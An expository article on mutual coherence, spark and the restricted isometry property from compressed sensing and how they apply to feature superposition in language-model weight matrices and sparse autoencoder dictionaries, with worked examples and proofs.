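# Restricted isometry and mutual coherence in learned neural weight matrices

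## Recovering sparse features from fewer dimensions

Mutual coherence and the restricted isometry property come from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a long vector with mostly zero entries from a much shorter list of measurements. Mutual coherence is the largest absolute cosine between any two different columns of a matrix. A matrix has the restricted isometry property when it roughly preserves the length of every vector with few nonzero entries. Engineers who build scanners or radar can choose a matrix with low coherence and the restricted isometry property, usually by drawing it at random. A neural network learns its matrices through training, and the usual training objective has no term for either property. Both still matter to researchers who study the insides of trained networks, because many of their methods assume that an input's features can be identified from a layer's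 activity even when there are far more possible features than dimensions in the layer.

### Features as directions

When a network processes an input, each of the d neurons in a layer takes a numerical value, called its activation, and these values form a vector h in d-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input, such as a sentence being a question or a picture containing a dog's snout. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear when each feature has its own direction in this space and h is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the strength of its feature.

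Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, give a simple illustration. They fed a vision network an image of an elephant, an image of a pink ball, and an image with both. The first two activation vectors, added together, came close to the third. Over ten further examples the match beat their baseline in the network's activations but not in the raw pixels. Ten examples are not many, and linearity is still a hypothesis about large networks, but the mathematics below assumes it. In symbols,

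h = Wx,

where W has d rows and n columns, the column w_j is the direction of feature j, and the entry x_j is the strength of feature j on this input.

If n is no larger than d, the columns can be mutually orthogonal, in which case the inner product of h with a unit-length w_j equals x_j. In superposition, n exceeds d, so the directions cannot all be orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition by training small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were rarely zero, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, the network represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

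In a d-dimensional space, only d directions can be mutually perpendicular, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with d. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes the regime of interest as a chain of inequalities: far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features.

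### Why the features must be sparse

When W has more columns than rows, h = Wx has infinitely many solutions whenever it has one. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the problem with a layer that represents colour in two dimensions. Red is assigned to (1, 0), green to (−1/2, √3/2) and blue to (−1/2, −√3/2), which are unit vectors 120 degrees apart. A colour is a triple (r, g, b) of amounts between 0 and 1. The dark red (1/3, 0, 0) maps to the point (1/3, 0). The salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) maps to the same point, because its green and blue parts cancel in the second coordinate and together subtract 2/3 from the first. No decoder can tell the two colours apart from that point, however much computation it uses.

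The three directions add up to zero, so W sends (1, 1, 1) to zero. Adding equal amounts of all three colours therefore never moves the point. For example, salmon is dark red plus 2/3 of each colour, so W sends salmon and dark red to the same point.

The ambiguity disappears if we allow only colours with at most two active components, none of them negative. If two different non-negative colours share a point, one equals the other plus some positive amount t of all three components. That colour therefore has three active components, which breaks the limit, so each point represents at most one permitted colour. The restriction excludes salmon and white, because both have three active components.

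Recovery here depends on the amounts being nonnegative. Yellow, (1, 1, 0), shares its point with (0, 0, −1), a colour made of minus one unit of blue, and both have at most two nonzero entries. If negative amounts are possible, these three directions separate only colours with a single active component. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) shows the same effect at larger scale, proving that for random matrices of zeros and ones, a sufficiently sparse nonnegative vector is with overwhelming probability the only nonnegative solution, sparse or otherwise. Most standard theorems allow entries of either sign, so their recovery guarantees can be too conservative when feature strengths are never negative.

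### When sparsity makes the answer unique

A vector is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero, and its support is the set of positions of its nonzero entries. The question is when Wx uniquely determines x among all k-sparse vectors, whose nonzero entries may be positive or negative.

Wx determines every k-sparse vector x exactly when W sends no nonzero vector with at most 2k nonzero entries to zero. If two different k-sparse vectors x and x′ have Wx = Wx′, then W sends their difference to zero, and that difference has at most 2k nonzero entries. Conversely, if W sends a nonzero vector z with at most 2k nonzero entries to zero, we can split those entries into two groups of at most k and write z = a − b, with one group in a and the other in b. Then a and b are different k-sparse vectors with Wa = Wb. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, prove this result together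 with an equivalent condition, that every set of 2k columns of W is linearly independent. At most d vectors in d-dimensional space can be linearly independent, so k cannot exceed d/2. For example, a layer with 4,096 neurons cannot determine every combination of 2,049 features, whatever its weights.

The spark of W is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) proves that k-sparse solutions are unique exactly when the spark exceeds 2k. The three colour directions have spark 3, so 1-sparse solutions are unique but 2-sparse solutions need not be, which agrees with the yellow example.

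Spark resembles rank, the largest number of independent columns, but the two can differ greatly. *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) gives a matrix of rank 4 and spark 3. If two tokens in a vocabulary have proportional embedding vectors, the spark of the embedding matrix is at most 2, even if the matrix has full rank.

At the other extreme, the spark can reach d + 1. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) point out in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling* that a matrix of independent Gaussian entries attains this with probability one. Trained weights probably come close too, apart from duplicated or empty columns, because an exact linear relation among a few columns of real-valued weights would be a coincidence. Spark is therefore a weak test in practice. Two columns a thousandth of a degree apart are linearly independent, yet the slightest noise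 in h would swap one feature for the other. More generally, Chou and colleagues note that independence of every 2k columns does not guarantee stable recovery when the measurements are noisy or x is only approximately sparse. Mutual coherence and restricted isometry measure how close the columns are to being dependent.

### Finding the sparse vector

Uniqueness guarantees that there is only one right answer but doesn't provide a way to find it. The direct method is to try every possible support of size k, solve for the entries on it, and check whether they reproduce h. With 1,000 features and 10 active, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ supports. A computer that checked a billion of them each second would need about eight million years, and the matrices of interest in language models are far larger. A fast method that works for every matrix is unlikely to exist. The problem is NP-hard, so such a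 method would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. Computing the spark is at least as hard.

Among all vectors z with Wz = h, basis pursuit picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, rather than the one with the fewest nonzero entries. This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. For the point (1/3, 0) in the colour example, the candidates are (1/3 + t, t, t) for every number t, and the sum is smallest at t = 0, which is dark red. The method fails for yellow. The sum for (1, 1, 0) is 2, but the sum for minus one unit of blue is 1, so basis pursuit returns minus one unit of blue. Requiring that no entry be negative fixes this.

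Orthogonal matching pursuit builds the support one column at a time. It computes the inner product of h with every (unit-length) column and takes the column with the largest absolute value. It then finds the best fit to h using the columns chosen so far, subtracts that fit, and repeats on the remainder until little is left. Bruckstein and colleagues estimate that this takes about k·d·n operations, against roughly nᵏ·k²·d for the exhaustive search. They also cite matrices on which this greedy method returns a vector with as many nonzero entries as h has dimensions, although a representation with only a few exists.

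### What a guarantee covers

Published results about these algorithms differ in two respects that discussions of superposition often run together.

Recovery conditions can be sufficient, necessary or both. A condition is sufficient if every matrix that meets it permits recovery, and necessary if every matrix that permits recovery meets it. A small mutual coherence is sufficient, as is a small restricted isometry constant, so a trained matrix that fails either test may still permit recovery. A spark above 2k is necessary for recovering every k-sparse vector, because a matrix that fails this test has two k-sparse vectors that no method can distinguish. Passing it doesn't guarantee that a fast algorithm will succeed. The null space property is both necessary and sufficient for basis pursuit to recover every k-sparse vector. It requires that in every nonzero vector that W sends to zero, any k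 entries have a smaller absolute sum than all the others together. In the colour example, those vectors are the multiples of (1, 1, 1). Any one entry has a smaller absolute value than the sum of the other two, so basis pursuit recovers every colour with one active component, of either sign. Any two entries have a larger sum than the third, so the property fails for k = 2, and basis pursuit does not recover yellow.

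The results also differ in which vectors x they cover. A worst-case guarantee holds for every k-sparse x, including one that an adversary picked after studying W, while a typical-case guarantee holds for most x drawn from a stated distribution. In *Thresholds for the Recovery of Sparse Solutions via L1 Minimization*, Donoho and Tanner (2006) compare the two cases to correcting malicious and random errors in a transmission, and compute sparsity thresholds for each when basis pursuit is used with large random matrices.

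The gaps are wide, as an experiment by Bruckstein and colleagues shows. They drew a random Gaussian matrix with 100 rows and 200 columns, generated sparse vectors at random, and ran both algorithms. The matrix had a mutual coherence of 0.424, so the coherence guarantee covered only vectors with a single nonzero entry, but both algorithms recovered vectors with up to 26. This difference reflects both the change from a sufficient condition to observed success and the change from every x to random x, so it does not measure the looseness of the coherence bound alone. The thresholds of Donoho and Tanner help separate the two effects, though they are only approximate at this size because they describe the limit of large matrices.

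| Nonzero entries, for d = 100 and n = 200 | What holds | Which x | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both algorithms recover x | Every x | Coherence guarantee, Bruckstein and colleagues |
| Up to about 9 | Basis pursuit recovers x | Every x | Limit theorem, Donoho and Tanner |
| Up to 26 | Both algorithms recovered x | Random x | Experiment, Bruckstein and colleagues |
| Up to about 38 | Basis pursuit recovers x | Most x | Limit theorem, Donoho and Tanner |
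| Up to 50 | Wx determines x, by exhaustive search if need be | Every x | Spark of 101 |

A sharper analysis raises the worst-case figure from 1 to about 9, and much of the remaining gap comes from allowing recovery to fail for rare vectors. If the entries of x are nonnegative, the two limit figures rise to about 13 and 56. The second exceeds 50, the point beyond which Wx no longer determines every signed x. *Spark Level Sparsity and the ℓ1 Tail Minimization* (2016) shows that when W has the largest possible spark, Wx still determines almost every x with between d/2 and d nonzero entries.

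Typical-case results depend on the assumed distribution of sparse vectors. In the 100-by-200 experiment, orthogonal matching pursuit did somewhat better than basis pursuit when the nonzero entries were Gaussian, but Bruckstein and colleagues report that this lead disappears when they are random signs. Real features also co-occur in patterns, such as "Christmas" with "December", whereas in most theorems and simulations the support is drawn uniformly at random.

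### Compressed sensing and the network's own decoder

Elhage and colleagues brought these conditions into the study of superposition. Their toy network compresses x to h = Wx and reconstructs it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), which takes one inner product per feature, adds a learned offset b, and sets negative results to zero. They chose the transpose of W for the readout partly on the intuition, taken from compressed sensing, that a trained W would be "almost orthonormal" on sparse vectors, which is the idea behind restricted isometry. They also listed limits of the analogy. Compressed sensing assumes a suitable matrix is given, whereas their network learns one and often ignores some features to make others easier to recover. An ignored feature has a column of zeros in W, and one such column reduces the spark to 1 even if the other columns are well suited to recovery.

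Their other caveat is that a network layer, which applies one linear map and one simple nonlinearity, is a much weaker decoder than an algorithm such as basis pursuit. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) later quantified the difference in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. With a well-chosen matrix, basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse x once d is of order k log(n/k). A linear readout that must be accurate for every such x needs d of order at least (k²/log k) log(n/k), and adding an offset and an activation function does not help much. Doubling the number of active features thus roughly doubles the width basis pursuit needs and nearly quadruples the width the layer needs.

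That near-quadratic requirement applies to the worst case. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that for any fixed support, a width of order k log n is enough for the same kind of readout, and argues that networks usually operate in this regime. However, the theorem's probability is over a random draw of the feature directions as well as over x, whereas a trained network has a specific W that was not drawn at random. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a typical-case result that keeps W fixed and randomises only which features are active. Its conditions depend on quantities computable from W, including the mutual coherence.

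## Choosing the matrix, the signal and the decoder to test

Theorems about sparse recovery start from a matrix W, a sparse vector x and an algorithm that recovers x from Wx. None of these is labelled in a trained language model. Many of the model's matrices could serve as W, and anyone testing one must also decide what is supposed to be sparse, what recovers it, and how to prepare the columns. These choices can determine whether the same weights look very poorly or well suited to recovery.

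### Four candidate matrices

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in its embedding matrix. A series of layers then adds further vectors to each token's vector, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. The transformer takes the inner product of the final vector with every column of its unembedding matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, its logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

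The embedding matrix is the easiest to test because its columns belong to known tokens and a researcher can read them from the model's files without running the model. It also has far more columns than dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) gives typical vocabularies of 30,000 to 130,000 tokens and widths of 768 to 8,192.

The unembedding matrix has the same advantages, but the network only takes inner products with its columns, whereas it adds embedding columns to the residual stream. Garg and colleagues call vectors that are added representation vectors and those used for inner products probe vectors. Two embedding columns with a large cosine are hard to tell apart in a sum. When two unembedding columns have a large cosine, a final vector that scores one token highly will usually score the other highly too, which may be desirable if both tokens fit the same contexts. Some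 models use the same matrix in both roles.

Most layers also contain a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons between two weight matrices. Each neuron's activation scales one column of the output matrix, and the block adds the sum to the residual stream. A researcher can observe both W and x here, recording the neurons' activations to check how many are near zero. However, each atom is a neuron's output direction, which may not be the direction of a feature. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP's activation function encourages features to line up with single neurons but doesn't guarantee it, and many neurons respond to several unrelated properties.

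The remaining candidate is the decoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to approximate activations as sparse combinations of learned directions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Each reconstructs an activation vector as a constant vector plus a weighted sum of decoder columns. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance.

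These columns are meant to be features, which makes the SAE decoder the most relevant of the four matrices to superposition. They are also estimates, since nobody knows the true features. Klindt and colleagues note that researchers therefore judge a dictionary by proxies such as how interpretable its atoms are. SAEs that differ only in their random seed learn partly different features. But Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that about 70 percent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 atoms had matches in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 atoms. Mutual coherence is a maximum over pairs of atoms, so a single badly estimated atom among the other 30 percent can determine it.

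Peng and colleagues also prove a uniqueness theorem that rests on two assumptions. The first is that W never shrinks a 2k-sparse vector below a fixed fraction of its length, which is the lower bound in the restricted isometry property. The second is that the data contain a rich variety of every combination of k features. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of this kind describes the activations exactly with fewer atoms, unless it sometimes uses at least 2k atoms at once. Measuring a learned decoder therefore partly tests whether the assumption about W is plausible.

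Real data may lack the variety that the uniqueness theorem requires. Suppose a layer represents each coloured shape as the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, and the vectors for red, blue, square and circle are orthonormal. A dictionary of these four atoms has coherence 0 and uses two atoms per activation. A dictionary with one atom for each combination, such as "red square", fits the same activations perfectly using one atom each. However, its atoms for "red square" and "red circle" have a cosine of 1/2, and its four atoms are linearly dependent because red square plus blue circle equals red circle plus blue square. The theorem does not apply here because nothing in the data is both red and blue.

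Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* describes the general problem that a method that decomposes a single layer's activations may find features that explain their statistics rather than those the model's computations use. In the comments, the Apollo researchers argue that training an SAE on one layer cannot show whether the model uses the combined or the separate description, because the model need not use the sparser one. Others reply that either description would still show which concepts the layer represents. That may be enough for interpretation, but it doesn't determine which coherence to report.

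### What is sparse

At the embedding, the signal at each position is a single token, so the vector x has one nonzero entry, equal to 1. Exact recovery then requires only that no two columns are identical. Guarantees for larger k become relevant only when the network combines several token vectors.

A sum of token vectors is a bag of words, where x holds the count of each token and the order is lost. In an average, the entries of x add up to 1. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, compute weighted averages of this sort. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, the documentation of a software library for inspecting transformers, notes that a head's weights over positions always add up to 1 and that the matrices through which a head passes its input have a low-rank product. For a first-layer head, W is therefore roughly that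 product times the embedding matrix, and the relevant dimension is the head's internal width. With a width of 128, the head's output cannot determine every combination of more than 64 tokens, even if the residual stream has thousands of dimensions.

Sparsity is a hypothesis for activations deeper in the network. Ivanitskiy and colleagues assume that every activation vector is close to a nonnegative combination of at most k feature directions. An SAE gives an estimate of k, but the figure of fewer than 300 active features is an average over tokens. A worst-case guarantee requires a limit on k that holds for every input, and it must also allow for the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In an MLP, a ReLU sets many activations exactly to zero, but the smoother activation functions in most recent models leave small nonzero values, so x is at best approximately sparse.

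The unembedding matrix has no natural sparse signal, because the network does not build its final vector by adding unembedding columns. A researcher can still test whether a sum of a few columns is decodable, but such a sum is not known to occur in the model, so the result describes only the geometry of the matrix.

### Token geometry and feature geometry

The columns of the embedding matrix W already form a perfectly sparse dictionary for the vectors that enter the network, since each vector uses only one atom. But this dictionary does not explain structure learned in training, such as why "cat" might be placed near "dog". The open question is whether the token vectors are themselves sparse combinations of a second dictionary, made of features that are not tokens. In symbols, W = DS, where D holds the hidden feature directions and each column of S records which features a token has.

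Earlier work found evidence of such structure in word vectors. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which the vector for "tie" is a combination of atoms that are not themselves word vectors. The most important of these atoms lie near words for clothing and words for competition records. If a transformer's embedding has this form, it arises differently than in the usual account of superposition, where a layer computes features and then packs them into a smaller space. At the embedding step, the network only looks up a stored vector. The evidence is easy to overrate because the embedding supplies only one data point per token. A dictionary as large as the vocabulary can fit the embedding exactly by giving each token its own atom. A smaller dictionary is informative only if dictionaries of that size fit the trained embedding much better than they fit a random embedding of the same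 shape.

A large cosine between two token embeddings can have a different meaning if the embeddings are combinations of features from a second dictionary. Suppose two tokens each combine three orthonormal features in equal amounts and share one of them. Their cosine is 1/3, even though distinct features have a cosine of 0. A feature such as sarcasm may also belong to no single token. Later layers compute its direction, so we may not be able to tell from the embedding columns how close that direction is to another feature's.

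Guha nevertheless uses the embedding as a proxy for feature geometry, arguing that tokens and features share one d-dimensional space and that the weight matrices act on both through inner products, so the network should tolerate similar amounts of overlap in each. Guha calls this an unproven hypothesis and adds that normalisation layers and learned weights could impose different constraints at different depths. Some of Guha's own measurements weaken the case. In models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, a token's two vectors are largely orthogonal, and the cosines within the two matrices have noticeably different distributions. If two sets of vectors for the same tokens differ this much, there is little reason to expect feature directions to match either set.

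Token directions can still carry much of the same information. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) builds a dictionary of 16,000 concepts from an unembedding matrix alone and compares it with an SAE of 16,384 features. When classifiers sorted documents using a few entries from each dictionary, the token-based one kept 92 to 100 percent of the SAE's above-chance accuracy, and matched it at 50 entries. However, its concepts detect types of token, and none represents "sports article", so a classifier has to combine evidence from many of them. A signal that is sparse in features may therefore be far from sparse in tokens, and a recovery guarantee for one dictionary does not transfer to the other.

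### Which decoder

The decoder determines which property of W matters.

| Decoder | How it estimates x | What W must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit | Minimises the sum of absolute entries | The null space property at sparsity k |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | Picks one column at a time | At each step, some active column matches the remainder better than every inactive one |
| Linear probe | Takes one inner product per feature, with a freely chosen vector | The probe responds to its own column and hardly at all to any k others combined |
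| Thresholded readout | Takes the inner product with the feature's own column, adds an offset and applies a ReLU | Interference from other features never lifts an inactive feature over the threshold or pushes an active one below it |

Basis pursuit and matching pursuit are suitable for testing whether an outside researcher could extract the features, and the probe and the thresholded readout for testing whether the next layer could use them.

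Mutual coherence can be a poor guide to whether a thresholded readout works. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an extreme case, with two features in one dimension. One feature has direction +1 and the other −1, and each is independently on with probability p. Mutual coherence is computed from absolute values, so here it is 1, its maximum. But a readout that applies a ReLU to the activation h for one feature and to −h for the other is right unless both are on. For p = 0.05, it explains about 95 percent of each feature's variance, whereas the best linear decoder explains half at any p. The readout works because the features are nonnegative and rarely on together, neither of which affects mutual coherence.

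### Preparing the columns

The first step in preparing the matrix is to remove columns that no input can use. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) trained models with the GPT-2 tokenizer, which has 50,257 tokens, but used a vocabulary size of 50,304, so 47 entries correspond to no token. Tokens that never occurred in training and SAE features that never activate raise a similar problem. Removing them narrows the question to the features in use, so a report should give the removal rule and the number removed. Removal should come before any averaging, because unused columns would shift the mean.

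**Folding in normalisation weights.** Before a layer reads the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard length, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. *Further comments*, a file of notes on TransformerLens, shows that these weights can be folded into the next matrix without changing the computation. For the unembedding, folding multiplies each coordinate of every column by the corresponding weight. The columns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but with weights of 2 and 1 they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine is 0.6. Both results are correct, because the folded columns describe overlap in the residual stream before the weights are applied and the raw columns describe it afterwards. The embedding has no single folded version, because many later layers read the same stream with different weights.

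Folding is a case of a more general freedom. Elhage and colleagues observe that applying any invertible map M to a word embedding and undoing it in the weights that follow leaves the model unchanged. The vectors that W sends to zero stay the same, so the spark and the null space property do too. The cosines change unless M is a rotation (possibly with a reflection or a uniform rescaling). In a transformer, the rescaling to a standard length removes most of this freedom, which is one reason that cosines in the residual stream are meaningful.

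**Subtracting the mean.** A vector shared by every column can dominate the cosines. Take the three colour directions from the previous section, which lie 120 degrees apart, and add a third coordinate s to each. The cosine between any two becomes

(s² − 1/2) / (s² + 1).

The cosine between any two of the three columns is −0.5 when s = 0, 0.85 when s = 3, and about 0.985 when s = 10. The mean of the columns is (0, 0, s), and subtracting it returns every cosine to −0.5. For s = 3, this centring lowers the mutual coherence from 0.85 to 0.5.

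In this example, lower coherence goes with worse recovery. The third coordinate equals s times the total amount of colour. With s = 3, dark red maps to (1/3, 0, 1) and salmon to (1/3, 0, 7), so the third coordinate separates two colours that shared a point in two dimensions, and centring deletes it. In general, if m is the mean column, the centred matrix sends x to Wx minus m times the sum of x's entries. For an average of token vectors, that sum is 1, so centring subtracts a known constant and loses no information. When the sum is unknown, centring discards information about it.

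Linear probes can still work when all the representation vectors share a large component. Garg and colleagues construct features whose directions all have cosines close to 1 with one another by adding one long vector to every representation direction and a different long vector to all the probes. The probes still recover every sparse x to the chosen accuracy because each is nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors. Garg and colleagues also show that this becomes impossible as all the vectors approach unit length and the permitted error shrinks, because in that limit different features must have orthogonal directions.

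There is a strong reason to centre the unembedding, because its uncentred coherence depends on an offset that has no effect on predictions. Subtracting m from every column lowers every logit by the same amount, so, as Stollenwerk and colleagues note, the softmax probabilities, the loss and the gradients all stay the same. Models that squash each logit before the softmax, as Gemma 2 does, are an exception. Stollenwerk and colleagues also cite earlier work that traces the shared vector to the running average of squared gradients in Adam, the usual training algorithm.

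Subtracting the mean embedding changes the vector that enters the first layer. The model's behaviour stays the same only if something else adds the mean back, such as a learned position vector added to every token. Both centred and uncentred values are worth reporting here.

"Centring" can also mean subtracting from each vector the average of its own d coordinates, as LayerNorm does. As TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py* explains, this deletes one direction of the residual stream, and a researcher can delete it from W as well. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction, so for these models the direction must stay in W.

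*Compression Hacking* (2025) describes a 2018 method that subtracts the mean word vector and then also removes the directions of highest variance. This may make the cosines much smaller, but the network can use the removed directions, so the test no longer applies to the network's actual matrix.

**Scaling columns to unit length.** The definition of mutual coherence in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* divides by the columns' lengths, so scaling the columns leaves the coherence unchanged. Scaling matters for restricted isometry, because a column of length 3 multiplies the squared length of a 1-sparse vector by 9, however well separated the columns are. Centring changes the lengths, so scaling should come after it. Scaling does not affect which supports are compatible with h, as long as each entry of x is multiplied by its column's old length. Templeton and colleagues use this convention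 for SAEs, defining a feature's activation as the encoder's output times the length of the decoder column.

Scaling the columns to unit length changes what basis pursuit minimises and what a simple readout returns, and the network uses the unscaled vectors. Suppose w₁ has length 1, w₂ has length 3, and their cosine is 1/2. When only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the activation's inner product is 1 with w₁ and 1.5 with w₂, so the readout ranks the wrong feature first. With unit columns the values are 1 and 0.5, and feature 1 ranks first. Unit columns are therefore appropriate for testing whether a separate algorithm could recover the features, but a test of the network's own readout has to keep the original lengths and offsets.

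## Computing mutual coherence and what it guarantees

Once the columns of W are ready, a few lines of code compute their mutual coherence. Written out, it is

μ = max over i ≠ j of |w_iᵀw_j| / (‖w_i‖ ‖w_j‖),

where ‖w_i‖ is the length of column i. The value is 0 if all the columns are orthogonal and 1 if two of them lie on the same line. A classical theorem turns this one number into a sparsity k up to which both basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit recover every x. For matrices with many more columns than rows, that k is small.

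### The computation

Let U be W with every column scaled to unit length. The product UᵀU is the Gram matrix, an n-by-n table of inner products. Its diagonal entries are all 1 and its other entries are the cosines. The computation has three steps:

1. Convert the weights to 32-bit numbers and divide each column by its length.
2. Split the columns into blocks of, say, 1,000, and multiply the transpose of each block by the block itself and by every later block.
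3. Set the diagonal of the Gram matrix to zero, take absolute values, and keep the largest entry found so far, together with the two columns that produced it.

The code should exclude the diagonal by position, because skipping every entry equal to 1 would also skip pairs of identical columns.

Computing the Gram matrix in blocks saves memory. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the whole matrix would fill 4.1 gigabytes, but a single block product fills only 4 megabytes. The vocabulary has about 512 million pairs of tokens, which take 2.1 × 10¹² multiplications with d = 4,096. A processor that does ten trillion a second finishes in 0.2 seconds. The work grows with the square of n, so a dictionary of 34 million atoms, the size of the largest that Templeton and colleagues trained, would take the same processor nearly three days at this width.

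Sampling pairs at random is much faster but can't replace the full computation, because a single extreme pair determines μ. A sample of one million pairs out of 512 million has a 0.2 percent chance of including that pair. Finding a pair with cosine 0.9 in the sample shows that μ is at least 0.9, but finding no such pair doesn't rule out a μ as high as 1.

### The smallest possible coherence

When n exceeds d, the columns cannot all be orthogonal, so μ has a positive minimum. The Welch bound is a lower bound on this minimum, derived by summing the squared entries of the Gram matrix in two ways.

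The Gram matrix of n unit vectors has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n. Its rank is at most d, so at most d of these eigenvalues are nonzero. The squares of d numbers with a fixed total have the smallest sum when the numbers are equal, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least d(n/d)² = n²/d. The same sum equals the sum of all the squared entries of the matrix. The diagonal contributes n, and each of the other n(n − 1) entries contributes at most μ². Therefore

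n + n(n − 1)μ² ≥ n²/d, which rearranges to μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

A matrix meets this bound exactly when its d eigenvalues are equal and its absolute cosines are all equal. Its columns then form an equiangular tight frame. The three colour directions used earlier are an example, since the bound for three vectors in two dimensions is 1/2 and every cosine between them is −1/2. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe the Gram matrix of such a frame as a low-rank, entry-by-entry approximation to the identity matrix.

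### The guarantee and its proof

Suppose that

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

Then every k-sparse x is the unique sparsest solution of Wz = Wx, and both basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit find it. Tropp (2004) traces the history of this theorem in *Greed is Good*. Donoho and Huo proved the basis pursuit part for matrices made of two orthonormal bases. Donoho and Elad extended it to general matrices, as did Gribonval and Nielsen in *Sparse representations in unions of bases*. Tropp proved the orthogonal matching pursuit part.

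The condition is easier to use in the form (2k − 1)μ < 1. To guarantee k = 2, μ must be below 1/3, and to guarantee k = 10, it must be below 1/19. The inequality is strict, so a coherence of exactly 1/3 guarantees only k = 1. The proofs below assume unit-norm columns.

Uniqueness requires every 2k columns to be linearly independent. Pick any 2k columns and suppose that some combination of them, with coefficients c₁, …, c₂ₖ, equals zero. Let c_i be the largest coefficient in absolute value. Taking the inner product of the combination with w_i gives

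c_i = −Σ c_j w_iᵀw_j, summed over the other 2k − 1 columns.

Each term on the right is at most μ|c_i| in absolute value, so |c_i| ≤ (2k − 1)μ|c_i|. Since (2k − 1)μ is below 1, c_i must be zero, and so must all the other coefficients. The 2k columns are therefore independent. The same condition makes every 2k-by-2k block of the Gram matrix diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Bruckstein and colleagues derive the same result from Gershgorin's theorem, which puts every eigenvalue of such a block within (2k − 1)μ of 1, so the restricted isometry constant of order 2k is at most (2k − 1)μ.

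Orthogonal matching pursuit first picks the column whose inner product with h is largest in absolute value. Let x₁ be the entry of x with the largest absolute value, and let w₁ be its column. The inner product of h with w₁ is x₁ plus interference from the k − 1 other active columns, so its absolute value is at least |x₁|(1 − (k − 1)μ). The inner product of h with an inactive column consists only of interference from the k active columns, so its absolute value is at most |x₁|kμ. The first pick is therefore active if 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which is again (2k − 1)μ < 1. After the algorithm subtracts its best fit, the remainder is still a combination of the same k columns, so the same argument applies to the next pick. The remainder is also orthogonal to every column already chosen, so the algorithm never picks a column twice and finds the whole support in at most k steps.

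Basis pursuit succeeds if W has the null space property. Let e be a nonzero vector that W sends to zero, and let ‖e‖₁ be the sum of its absolute entries. Taking the inner product of We = 0 with w_i shows that |e_i| ≤ μ(‖e‖₁ − |e_i|), so

|e_i| ≤ μ‖e‖₁ / (1 + μ).

Any k entries of a nonzero null space vector make up at most kμ/(1 + μ) of the sum of its absolute values. This bound is below one half exactly when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, so the other entries then have the larger sum, which is the null space property. Bruckstein and colleagues also prove a version for columns of unequal length, in which basis pursuit weights each entry of x by the length of its column.

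### Six directions in three dimensions

A regular icosahedron has 12 corners, which form six opposite pairs. The lines joining opposite corners are its six long diagonals. With φ = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618, the golden ratio, six vectors along them are

(0, 1, φ), (0, 1, −φ), (1, φ, 0), (1, −φ, 0), (φ, 0, 1), (−φ, 0, 1).

Each of the six vectors has squared length 1 + φ², and the inner product of any two of them is φ or −φ. Every absolute cosine is therefore φ/(1 + φ²) = 1/√5 ≈ 0.447. The Welch bound for d = 3 and n = 6 is √(3/15), also 1/√5, so the six directions form an equiangular tight frame.

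The guarantee requires k < (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618, so it covers only k = 1. No other test could do better here, because k cannot exceed d/2 = 1.5.

### A vocabulary-sized example

Now take d = 4,096 and n = 32,000, roughly the shape of a language model's embedding matrix. The Welch bound is

√(27,904 / (4,096 × 31,999)) ≈ 0.0146.

A matrix that met this bound would guarantee k = 34. Such a matrix may or may not exist for this d and n, but some matrices come close. Tropp notes that in some dimensions one can combine many orthonormal bases and keep the coherence at 1/√d. With real entries, this works for up to d/2 + 1 bases when d is a power of four, as 4,096 is. Eight such bases supply 32,768 columns with a coherence of 1/64, and any 32,000 of them guarantee k = 32.

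Random matrices do much worse. The cosine between two random directions is nearly Gaussian, with standard deviation 1/√d, here 1/64. The largest of 512 million such cosines is about six standard deviations from zero, so μ is about 6/64, or 0.094, which guarantees k = 5. For random matrices in general, Bruckstein and colleagues give a typical coherence proportional to √(log(dn)/d).

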